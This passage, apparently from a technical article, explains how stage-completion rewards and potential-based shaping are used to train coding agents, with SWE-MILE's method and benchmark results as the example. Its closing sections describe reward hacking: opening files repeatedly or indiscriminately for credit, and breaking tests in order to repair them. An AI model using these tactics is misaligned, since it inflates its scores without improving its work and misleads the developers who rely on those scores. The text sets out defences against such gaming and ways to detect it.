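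A developer can use the lines together to find what the agent does badly. Only 100 of the 2,500 runs still failed to compile after one error message, so better use of compiler output would raise the pass rate by at most 4 percentage points. In 450 runs, the agent edited the right place but wrote a patch that failed. By the audit's estimate, about 112 of the 750 failed runs ended with a correct patch, and many of those are probably among the 450. It makes sense to remove them from that count before judging the agent's weaknesses.

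### Stage scores as training rewards

Developers also use scores to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions in high-reward runs more likely. The usual reward for a coding agent is 1 if the final code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Every action in a run then gets the same credit, so training discourages a good search in a failed run as much as the bad edit that followed it.

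Rewards for completing stages could separate the two, but they can also change which behaviour gets the most reward. If an agent earns 0.1 each time it opens a relevant file, it can earn more by opening one file twenty times than by fixing the bug.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method gives each state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher the closer the state is to the goal. An action that leads from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

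F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Over a run with T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state always has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every strategy gets the same extra total, and the strategy that was best without the extra rewards is still best with them.

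For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and finding a file raises the potential from 0 to 0.5. The agent earns 0.45. If its next action returns it to the earlier state, it loses 0.5, which is 0.45 after one step's discount, so going back and forth earns nothing.

The proof is about which strategy is best, not whether training will find it. The extra rewards help because they give the model information earlier in the run. They don't correct a bad final reward, so training will still favour a wrong fix if the tests accept it.

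### SWE-MILE's two milestones

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, based a training method for coding agents on this idea. For repair tasks, they use two potentials. Navigation is the average exposure of the relevant files, where a file counts 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. Verification depends on the hidden tests:

verification = share of fail-to-pass tests fixed − 0.1 if any pass-to-pass test is broken − 0.5 × share of pass-to-pass tests broken

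potential = 0.05 × navigation + 0.2 × verification

Each action earns the change in potential that it causes. Suppose a task has two relevant files, two fail-to-pass tests and 200 pass-to-pass tests:

| Action | Navigation | Verification | Potential | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search lists both files | 0.2 | 0 | 0.010 | +0.010 |
| The agent reads both | 1.0 | 0 | 0.050 | +0.040 |
| An edit fixes one test and breaks four old ones | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.128 | +0.078 |
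| Another edit repairs the four | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.150 | +0.022 |
| The agent reads both files again | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0 |

Earlier actions also receive a small, discounted share of the credit given to later actions, because a good edit often depends on an earlier search. A second copy of the environment repeats each edit and runs the tests in parallel, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the results. This added only about two seconds per run.

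Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python tasks and averaged four attempts per benchmark task:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per task on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO, a standard method, with the final result as reward | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| SWE-MILE without milestones | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE without verification | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
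| SWE-MILE without navigation | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

The full method scored 10.2 points higher than the untrained model on Verified and 8.5 points higher on Pro, but over half of the gain on Verified came from training on final results. The fairest comparison is with the version that differs only in having no milestones. Adding milestones raised the score by 4.4 points on Verified and 4.6 on Pro, and the agent needed about 30% fewer turns.

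Navigation's contribution is less certain. Removing it lowered the scores by only 1.8 and 1.3 points, and the results have no error margins. Cui and colleagues also report the best of several versions saved during training, which tends to favour scores that are high by chance.

SWE-MILE doesn't fully preserve the 1999 guarantee. Its formula for the change in potential omits γ, it adds backward credit, and a failed run keeps the credit it has earned because the potential doesn't return to zero at the end. The size of the milestone rewards therefore matters. When Cui and colleagues raised the weights too far, performance fell.

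### How an agent can game a stage score

Once a stage score becomes a reward, an agent can learn to raise it without getting better at the stage. It might open files only for the credit, or break a test and repair it to earn the repair bonus.

SWE-MILE blocks the simplest ways to game the score. It records only the highest exposure each file has reached, so reading the file again adds nothing, and a failed attempt to open a file doesn't count. Breaking a test lowers the score by at least as much as repairing it later raises it, and the scaffold reverses any change to the protected test files.

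However, the navigation score measures recall but not precision, so an agent that opens every file in a project gets full navigation credit. The incentive to do this is weak, since navigation adds at most 0.05 to the potential while a solved task earns 1. The drop in turns is also some evidence that the trained agent doesn't open files indiscriminately, although a single command can print many files. Comparing the precision of its file search before and after training would test this directly.

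If the list of relevant files comes from the reference patch, training could also teach the agent to look where maintainers usually make changes, even when a change elsewhere would be better.

A developer who rewards a stage score should therefore judge the result by measures that were not part of the reward. After rewarding file recall, for instance, the developer could check search precision, the pass rate on new projects and reviewers' verdicts on a sample of patches. If recall rises but none of these improves, the agent has probably learned to earn the reward without getting better at the work.
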